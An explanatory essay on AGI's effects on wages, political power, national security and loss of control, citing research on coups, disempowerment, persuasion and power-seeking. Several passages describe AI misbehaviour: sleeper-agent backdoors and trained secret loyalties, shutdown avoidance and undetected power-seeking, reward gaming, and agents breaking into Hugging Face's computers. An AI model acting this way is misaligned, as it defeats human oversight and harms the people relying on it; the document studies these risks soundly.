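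Wages don't fall to zero, because human work frees some compute for other uses. But no employer would pay more for an hour of work than it would cost to have AI do the same work. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

That share could take a while to become small. Restrepo uses estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ calculations a second for a human brain, or about $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$ for eight billion people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at about $10^{22}$. If that grew 3.75-fold a year, the rate given earlier for hardware and investment together, it would match the total for human brains in seven to ten years. It would take longer if investment slowed, and less time if AI needed fewer calculations than a brain for the same work.

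Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI, because they could otherwise do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they used to. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to exactly what people would earn with no machines to help them, so workers are no worse off than in that economy but much worse off than today. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that a gain over an economy without automation doesn't mean a gain over today's partly automated one.

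The guarantee has a second weakness, which Restrepo acknowledges. A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Suppose AI reduces the price of an hour of any kind of work from $40 to $10. A worker whose hourly pay falls to $10 can still buy as many haircuts and legal letters as before, because these have become cheaper too. But she can't pay the same rent unless land has also become cheaper.

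How fast workers have to adjust depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, companies automate each task only when they can afford the compute, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and each new ability has to wait for better algorithms, a single advance may automate the last task in an occupation that AI could not do, affecting all its workers at once. Restrepo expects temporarily high pay for people whose tasks AI still cannot do and sudden losses for others.

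Physical work could slow these changes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* starts by observing that machines often need far more computation to move around and handle objects than to do arithmetic or logic. People would keep a significant share of income for as long as an essential physical task remained too expensive to automate. Thompson and colleagues add that people sometimes pay for the human element itself, so a machine that ran faster than every athlete wouldn't replace the Olympics.

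In Restrepo's model, the economy grows richer, but most of the income goes to whoever owns the compute. He suggests paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land. Either policy could make people without savings much better off than they are now, if they still had enough political influence to get it enacted.

### Evidence up to late 2026

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in the first version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a year earlier. They found no widespread loss of jobs. The task model may explain the difference, since beginners often do the well-defined parts of a job, while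 experienced staff handle the exceptions.

The competing explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Firms that cut back tend to stop hiring beginners first. The Stanford study compares workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but not for shocks that fall mainly on its junior programmers. The gap kept widening after the Federal Reserve began lowering rates in September 2024, which counts somewhat against the interest-rate explanation. I think AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but the data don't show how much.

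AI adoption is growing steadily from a low level. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At half a percentage point a month, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. A firm that drafts a few emails with AI counts the same as one that has reorganised around it, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

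Software is where bottlenecks are easiest to see. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work of a release:

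$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3$$

The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users report. This split is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. The flat downloads suggest another limit, which is how much new software people want or have time to try.

These figures don't reliably indicate whether AGI is near. Employment data reflect what employers have done with AI, often with a delay, and a narrow tool that did only beginners' tasks could also have produced the gap among young workers. Small effects don't show that AGI is far off, either. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never automates its last 3% of tasks.

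More detailed data on tasks would help. If software releases began to rise as fast as coding activity, for instance, that would suggest AI was also taking over testing and planning. The share of income going to capital is harder to interpret. It should rise if machines take over more and more essential work, but in American private business it had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, before most firms used AI.

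## Who would hold power, within countries and between them?

A government can replace lost wages by taxing the owners of machines and distributing the money. Whether it does depends partly on how much it still needs the people it would be paying. Rulers have always relied on large numbers of people to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and carry weapons, which gives those people some power over them, since they can stop work or refuse an order. AI that does most intellectual work would weaken that power, and robots and drones would weaken it further.

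### Coups that need fewer people

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Members of the elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed after three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

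A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. If a plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each does so with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

If AI under the plotters' control replaces 15 of the commanders, only five people have to agree, and the chance rises to $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The true odds would differ because real commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, but each person AI replaces is one fewer who might refuse, resign or warn a journalist.

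Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to get such obedience. In one, a head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that follows the leader's orders. This might begin as an efficiency measure, and nobody would notice the danger until the leader cancelled an election and the whole administration complied.

A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. Somebody at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help one particular person take power. If the company used that model to build later ones, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. Armed forces that bought several different systems might then find that all of them served the same person. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. Their model wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted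 security flaws when told it was 2024. A loyalty that required long-term planning would be much harder to build than this date trigger.

People plotting a takeover might also have better AI than everyone else. A few people at a company or in a government could use an unreleased model to plan the takeover, break into computers and design weapons. Recursive self-improvement would make this more dangerous, since a lead of a few months could grow into the equivalent of several years.

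None of this requires AI to replace a whole army. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene. Even so, today's armies consist overwhelmingly of people, and drones need crews to repair and load them. A leader could probably do without officials sooner than without soldiers.

The proposed remedies are to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, to let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and to give legislatures and courts access to AI as good as the executive's. AI could also make coups harder, because plotters could not coerce a model trained to refuse unlawful orders by threatening its family, as they could with a person. Replacing people with AI could therefore protect a constitution or destroy it, depending on who can change the AI's instructions.

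### The intelligence curse

People could also lose influence without anyone breaking the law. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies treat ordinary people well largely because they profit from their work, and that AGI would remove this incentive. In an essay of the same name, Drago describes the present arrangement as a feedback loop. The state builds schools if schooling raises people's earnings and therefore its own revenue, and companies offer paid family leave if it attracts better staff.

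Suppose a state spends $120,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a tax rate of 40%, the state gets back $160,000. If competition from AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the state gets back $40,000, and a government that considered only its budget would stop paying for that education.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners, then lay off staff from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. They imagine AI that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In their most speculative stage, a few companies have no human staff. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and the value of personal relationships could slow this down. They worry more about social mobility, because people who start without capital would no longer be able to earn their way to wealth or influence.

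The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals are often governed worse. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from such resources instead of from taxing its people's work. It can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends it.

These states have a mixed record. Drago's list of them includes Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but also Norway, one of the world's most stable democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain places or periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada used resource revenues to industrialise and stayed democratic throughout.

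Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil reserves in 1969, so solid institutions may protect a country if they exist before the money arrives. That is encouraging for today's democracies. But because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that test. Their citizens have little say in government but receive generous benefits, so "neglect" doesn't quite describe their treatment. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have even less say than citizens. Doing work that a state needs doesn't guarantee political power, so losing that work may matter less than Drago and Laine think, at least where people have other sources of power.

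AI also differs from oil in that a leading model loses most of its value once a competitor releases a better one, whereas oil left in the ground does not deteriorate. A government that relied on AI for its income would have to keep investing, though mainly in chips and power stations.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument, which doesn't assume that anyone is plotting to seize power or that AI seeks it. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems can't run without people. They think we underestimate the importance of this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

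People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies produce those things. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. As AI improves, a company that has people check every decision becomes slower than its competitors, and fewer people train for work they expect machines to take over. More income then goes to the owners of AI, and more spending goes to data centres and other things AI needs.

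People could lose influence this way while getting richer. If consumer spending doubled from 70 to 140 while the economy grew from 100 to 1,000, consumers would direct 14% of the economy instead of 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas by itself, so a harmful idea might spread even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney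 after a few lines of prompting.

The state depends on people to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. If AI companies paid most of the tax, the state would lose less by ignoring everyone else. Automated surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it started, and drones would fire on a crowd even when human soldiers might refuse. AI-drafted laws might become so complicated that nobody could use them without AI.

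Kulveit and colleagues think that these systems could just as well make one another worse as keep one another in check. If people lose their wages, for instance, the obvious remedy is state support, but that would make them more dependent on the state just when it depends less on them. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so gain rules and public attitudes that bring in more profit.

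Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. AI now also threatens many professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička expects countries' paths to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy.

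This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", but the examples are less reassuring. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the army put the revolt down. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios needed them back at work. AI would reduce employers' need for workers, and strikes depend on that need, so workers who want lasting protection would do well to get it early.

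Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could show who is right, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. If these rose while voters could still pass laws that AI companies opposed, Jedlička's view would look stronger. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the decline they describe.

### Elections, property, law and competition

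Governments can look after people whose work they don't need, and pensioners are the best example. They do little paid work, but they vote, and politicians in democracies compete to protect their pensions. A population that lived on public payments might have the same kind of influence, but only as long as officials count the votes honestly and defeated governments leave office. AI-enabled coups threaten both conditions.

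Property could protect people too, since anyone who owned shares in AI companies would gain as those companies grew. But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve, so most people would need the state to give them a stake first. Property rights and legal limits on rulers also depend on courts, and on officials or machines to carry out court orders.

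Competition between AI providers makes exclusive access harder to keep. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index, for example, equals less than two months of progress at the recent pace. Unreleased models could be further ahead, and a lead could grow if AI sped up research at one company much more than at the others.

But competition also drives gradual disempowerment, because a company that keeps people in charge would fall behind rivals that don't. A remedy for one of these dangers can easily make another worse. A single national AI project, for example, would relieve the competitive pressure but give a few people control of the most capable AI.

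### How well AI persuades people

Elections protect people less if whoever controls the best AI can change voters' minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI. The researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

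The strongest debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
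| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Of the participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

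The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

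In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But a campaign that reaches people in the week before an election doesn't need its effect to last for months. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

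The experiments also do not test the hardest part of persuasion in practice, getting people's attention. Participants were paid to chat with a stranger, for a median of 14 minutes in the political experiments, but most voters would ignore a stranger's message. A shift of a few points in agreement with a policy also does not necessarily change how people vote.

AI could still matter because it can hold so many conversations at once. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would take human canvassers about 117 working years, while AI could hold them all in a day. If this becomes cheap, small charities and local campaigners would benefit, as would rich parties. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still have influence, because they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

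### Five security problems

Between countries, the worry is that AGI could change who is able to defeat whom. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025):

1. AGI might give its first owner a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, by strengthening some economies more than others or, for example, by making it easier to find forces that rely on hiding.
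3. It might help people without expert training to build weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act on their own in ways that people can't control.
5. The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, even if nobody ever builds it.

Mitre and Predd warn that a policy aimed at one problem can worsen another. For instance, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon before its rivals gives them a reason to rush too, which leaves everyone less time to test whether their systems are safe.

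### Why a suspected lead is dangerous

Fear that a rival is ahead can cause instability even if no one has a decisive lead. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the fear had already helped to speed up American missile programmes. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a similar effect in AI, an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive.

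A simple model shows when such a fear could lead to an attack. Let $q$ be the probability, in a government's judgement, that a rival's AI project will give it a decisive lead. Let $r$ be the chance that an attack on the project would prevent this, $L$ the harm of being dominated, and $C$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. On these terms alone, attacking looks worthwhile if

$$q > \frac{C}{rL}$$

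If domination would be 20 times as bad as the losses from an attack, and an attack has an even chance of working, the threshold is 10%. The government might then attack even though it thought the rival would probably fail. It could instead speed up its own project, but that would raise the rival's estimate of $q$ in turn.

The calculation depends on how decisive a lead in AI could be, and a large military lead has not always been decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still tightened its control of Eastern Europe in those years. To dominate a nuclear-armed country today, a rival would have to disable that country's submarines and mobile missiles almost simultaneously. Few leaders would risk their own cities on an untested system designed to do this, but they might still worry that a rival's leaders would.

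### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to turn this fear into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks led the group that defined AGI in the way described earlier, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, if one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

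Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this situation, because data centres are hard to defend. To make it more stable, they propose that states say clearly what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

The name recalls nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an unmistakable act. Sabotage has to come earlier, while the AI project is unfinished and its purpose is open to dispute. The proposal therefore works only if states can see what their rivals are doing and know how much progress is too much.

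A large data centre is easy to spot because it uses as much electricity as a city and shows up on satellite images, but the images don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nor do they reveal better algorithms. Spies inside a company could learn more, but only as much as the company itself understands, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want companies to protect their models from theft, which works against their strategy because better security would make it harder for rivals to monitor progress.

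Agreeing on a threshold is harder still. A state might threaten to act once AI more than doubled the speed of a rival's research. But even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only estimate that the speed-up at the company was between 1.3-fold and threefold. A foreign intelligence agency would know less, and would learn it later. If research were going at three times its normal speed, a report six months old would miss 18 months of ordinary progress. A low threshold would lead states to sabotage ordinary commercial work, while a high one might lead them to act too late.

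Sabotage might not achieve much either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. An AI project would be harder to set back for long, because engineers can store copies of a model in many places and will remember how they built it. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a state might mistake its own programming error for sabotage by a rival.

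The proposal is more convincing as a warning than as a plan. The risk of sabotage gives both sides a reason to negotiate, as the United States and China began to do in 2026, but it doesn't give them the reliable information that makes nuclear deterrence fairly stable. The same risk also gives a government reasons to move its best AI to a secret, heavily guarded site where only a few people can use it, and such exclusive access would make a coup at home more likely.

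### Ding's case for adoption over invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain economic power from a general-purpose technology by using it throughout their economies, and that this takes decades. In his account, the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to thousands of businesses matters most.

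Ding supports this with three industrial revolutions. France had excellent scientists in the late eighteenth century, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and improve machines. A century later Germany led the world in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through its factories and became the larger industrial power. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. But American industry used computers more widely, partly because American universities had trained more people in software, and Japan did not catch up.

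A late start can matter less than slow adoption. Suppose one country gets AGI two years before another, but 5% of its firms adopt it each year, compared with 10% in the other country. The second country catches up four years after the first gets AGI. By year ten, 80% of its firms use AGI, compared with 50% in the first.

Ding has applied the same reasoning to China, which he finds much stronger at inventing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, having the best model is a poor predictor of which country will gain most from AI, and governments should focus more on training engineers and on how many ordinary firms use AI well.

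His theory has two main limits. First, it explains economic power, but a sudden military advantage might not need wide adoption. The atomic bomb changed the balance between states without spreading through anyone's economy. Second, the theory is based on technologies that people had to install, whereas capable AI might help with its own adoption. If an intelligence explosion made a lead of a few months equivalent to one of many years, the country that started first might get too far ahead for others to catch up through wider adoption.

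The bottlenecks described in the last section make Ding's view more plausible for the next several years, when firms will still need people to redesign their work around AI. A government that shared his view would have little reason to attack a rival's data centre, because the attack would leave the rival's engineers, universities and factories in place.

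## Could people lose control of such systems, or be harmed by their misuse?

AI might pursue aims that nobody intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. An AI that follows every instruction is also dangerous, because it would help someone who wanted to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid.

### Carlsmith's six premises

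In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out the loss-of-control argument step by step. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith asks how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity.

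Carlsmith splits the question into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and he published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | His total if this premise were certain | Superforecasters, 2023 |
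|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 12.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% | 5% |
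| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates gives

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. Halving any one estimate halves the result. The two estimates of 40% leave the most room for an increase, since certainty about either would raise the total to about 13%.

On the third premise, Carlsmith notes that machine learning finds systems that behave well by some measure, but doesn't let developers choose or read the aims behind that behaviour. He weighs this against companies' good reasons not to release a system they distrust, and adds that ordinary testing should expose many problems. On the fifth premise, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but would still fall far short of ending human power.

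Events since 2021 are mostly relevant to the first two premises, because companies now earn money from agents that plan and act for hours. If both premises were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the overall estimate would be about 10%. Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He doesn't put much weight on the exact number. His most optimistic inputs gave about 1% and his most pessimistic about 40%, and he says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

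The superforecasters put the overall probability at 1%. They gave the first three premises together twice the probability that Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three about one-fiftieth of his figure (0.5% against 25%). Most of the gap on the last three concerns whether people would contain the first serious failures. Part of it is philosophical, because the superforecasters doubted that a permanent loss of human power would necessarily be a catastrophe.

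Carlsmith agrees that they might. A frightening accident could lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. He worries that this process could fail if AI improves too quickly, if careful companies lose out to careless ones, or if a system behaves well for years because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk of being caught.

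Splitting an argument into premises can distort the estimate. People rarely give a premise a probability close to 100%, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that the report should examine how people would reach lasting safety rather than how they might avoid a catastrophe. If safety required four independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, all four would go right only 41% of the time. The same person could find both the premises for catastrophe and the premises for safety reasonable, yet get very different estimates of the risk from them.

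### Why power is useful for many goals

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom's list of such aims includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

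OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden and the seekers only for finding them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves by locking blocks in place, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps first. Players received no reward for holding a ramp, but they learned to control the ramps because doing so helped either team win.

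An AI can cause harm without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during storms. The other town suffers, but engineers can fix the fault the next day. The danger would be much greater if the AI broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the engineers from removing it.

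Carlsmith treats the link between bad objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, even when it would help them. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing the power-seeking developers can see may reward a system for seeking power undetected.

### What Turner's theorems prove

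Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed the coffee argument mathematically. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward, called the optimal policy. In their theorems, they count how many ways of distributing the same rewards among the states make a given action the best one.

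Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of three states. One is shutdown, and it can reach the other two only if it stays switched on. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, avoiding it would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

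Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most total reward an agent can collect starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward shutdown gives. A state that lets the agent choose the better of two places to stay has a power of 2/3.

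The general result is that, under most distributions of the rewards, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, and the best policies tend to lead to them. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies early loses access to thousands of later positions, so survival is best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. In the original theorems, "most" meant only "at least half". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this to at least three-quarters for one small example.

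The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained models are imperfect and operate in a world that doesn't meet those conditions. Developers also try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in this sense would take it away from anyone else.

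### Gallow's and Thorstad's replies

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires make some choices more likely but don't guarantee them. He agrees that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but getting rid of people might close options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important element of truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, but adds that the thesis doesn't predict what an agent will do in the many situations where no option clearly gives more power than another.

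Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI system might benefit from power without being willing to harm people to get it. The argument for catastrophe needs to show that AI systems would seek power even at catastrophic harm to humans, but he finds that its defenders mostly support the weaker claim that power would be useful to such systems.

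His objection to the theorems imagines that developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world by Turner's method of counting, so the agent would go there under most reward functions. If agents would do this, developers could easily make them harmless. But a sensible agent might see that all the sheep-counting amounts to the same thing and stay out. In that case, the number of states is a poor predictor of behaviour, and the theorems are also weak evidence about how agents would respond to shutdown.

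This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on counting states, but the coffee robot example doesn't, because an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to keep working on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar reply, that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. The paper concedes that this argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, and so can't predict what an agent will do.

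How strong the incentive is, and what holds it back, depends on training. Thorstad describes two ways training goes wrong. The first is a badly specified reward, where developers reward something slightly different from what they want. An agent that was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. The second is goal misgeneralization, where a system learns an aim that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys became plentiful.

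Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it will act after hours of work with software tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, even though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

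### Extinction or controllable designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a far worse outcome than Carlsmith does. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They argue that developers grow AI more than they design it, and that nobody can read a system's aims from the settings that training produces.

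Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution, which selected people for having children but gave them desires only loosely tied to having them. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception. A superintelligence might likewise have desires that led it to behave well in training but would lead it to behave badly once it had more power. People would then be in its way, or would be using energy and materials it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would get only one attempt, because they can test a safety method only on systems too weak to defeat them, and the method might fail on the first system strong enough to do so.

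The analogy with evolution supports the claim that a system's aims can drift from what its training rewards, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the argument. AI developers can, to some extent, inspect their results, write down what they want and retrain a system that goes wrong, and evolution involves none of these steps. Extinction would also be nearly certain only if most of Carlsmith's later premises had probabilities close to 100%, including the ones about people failing to respond.

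Yann LeCun expects AI to be controllable, and has proposed a system that can act only in ways that satisfy objectives and guardrails built in by engineers. This might prevent the drift that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but somebody would still have to specify the guardrails correctly. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have also argued that people who expect AI to want power are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner's theorems answer part of that objection, because they don't assume any instinct for power.

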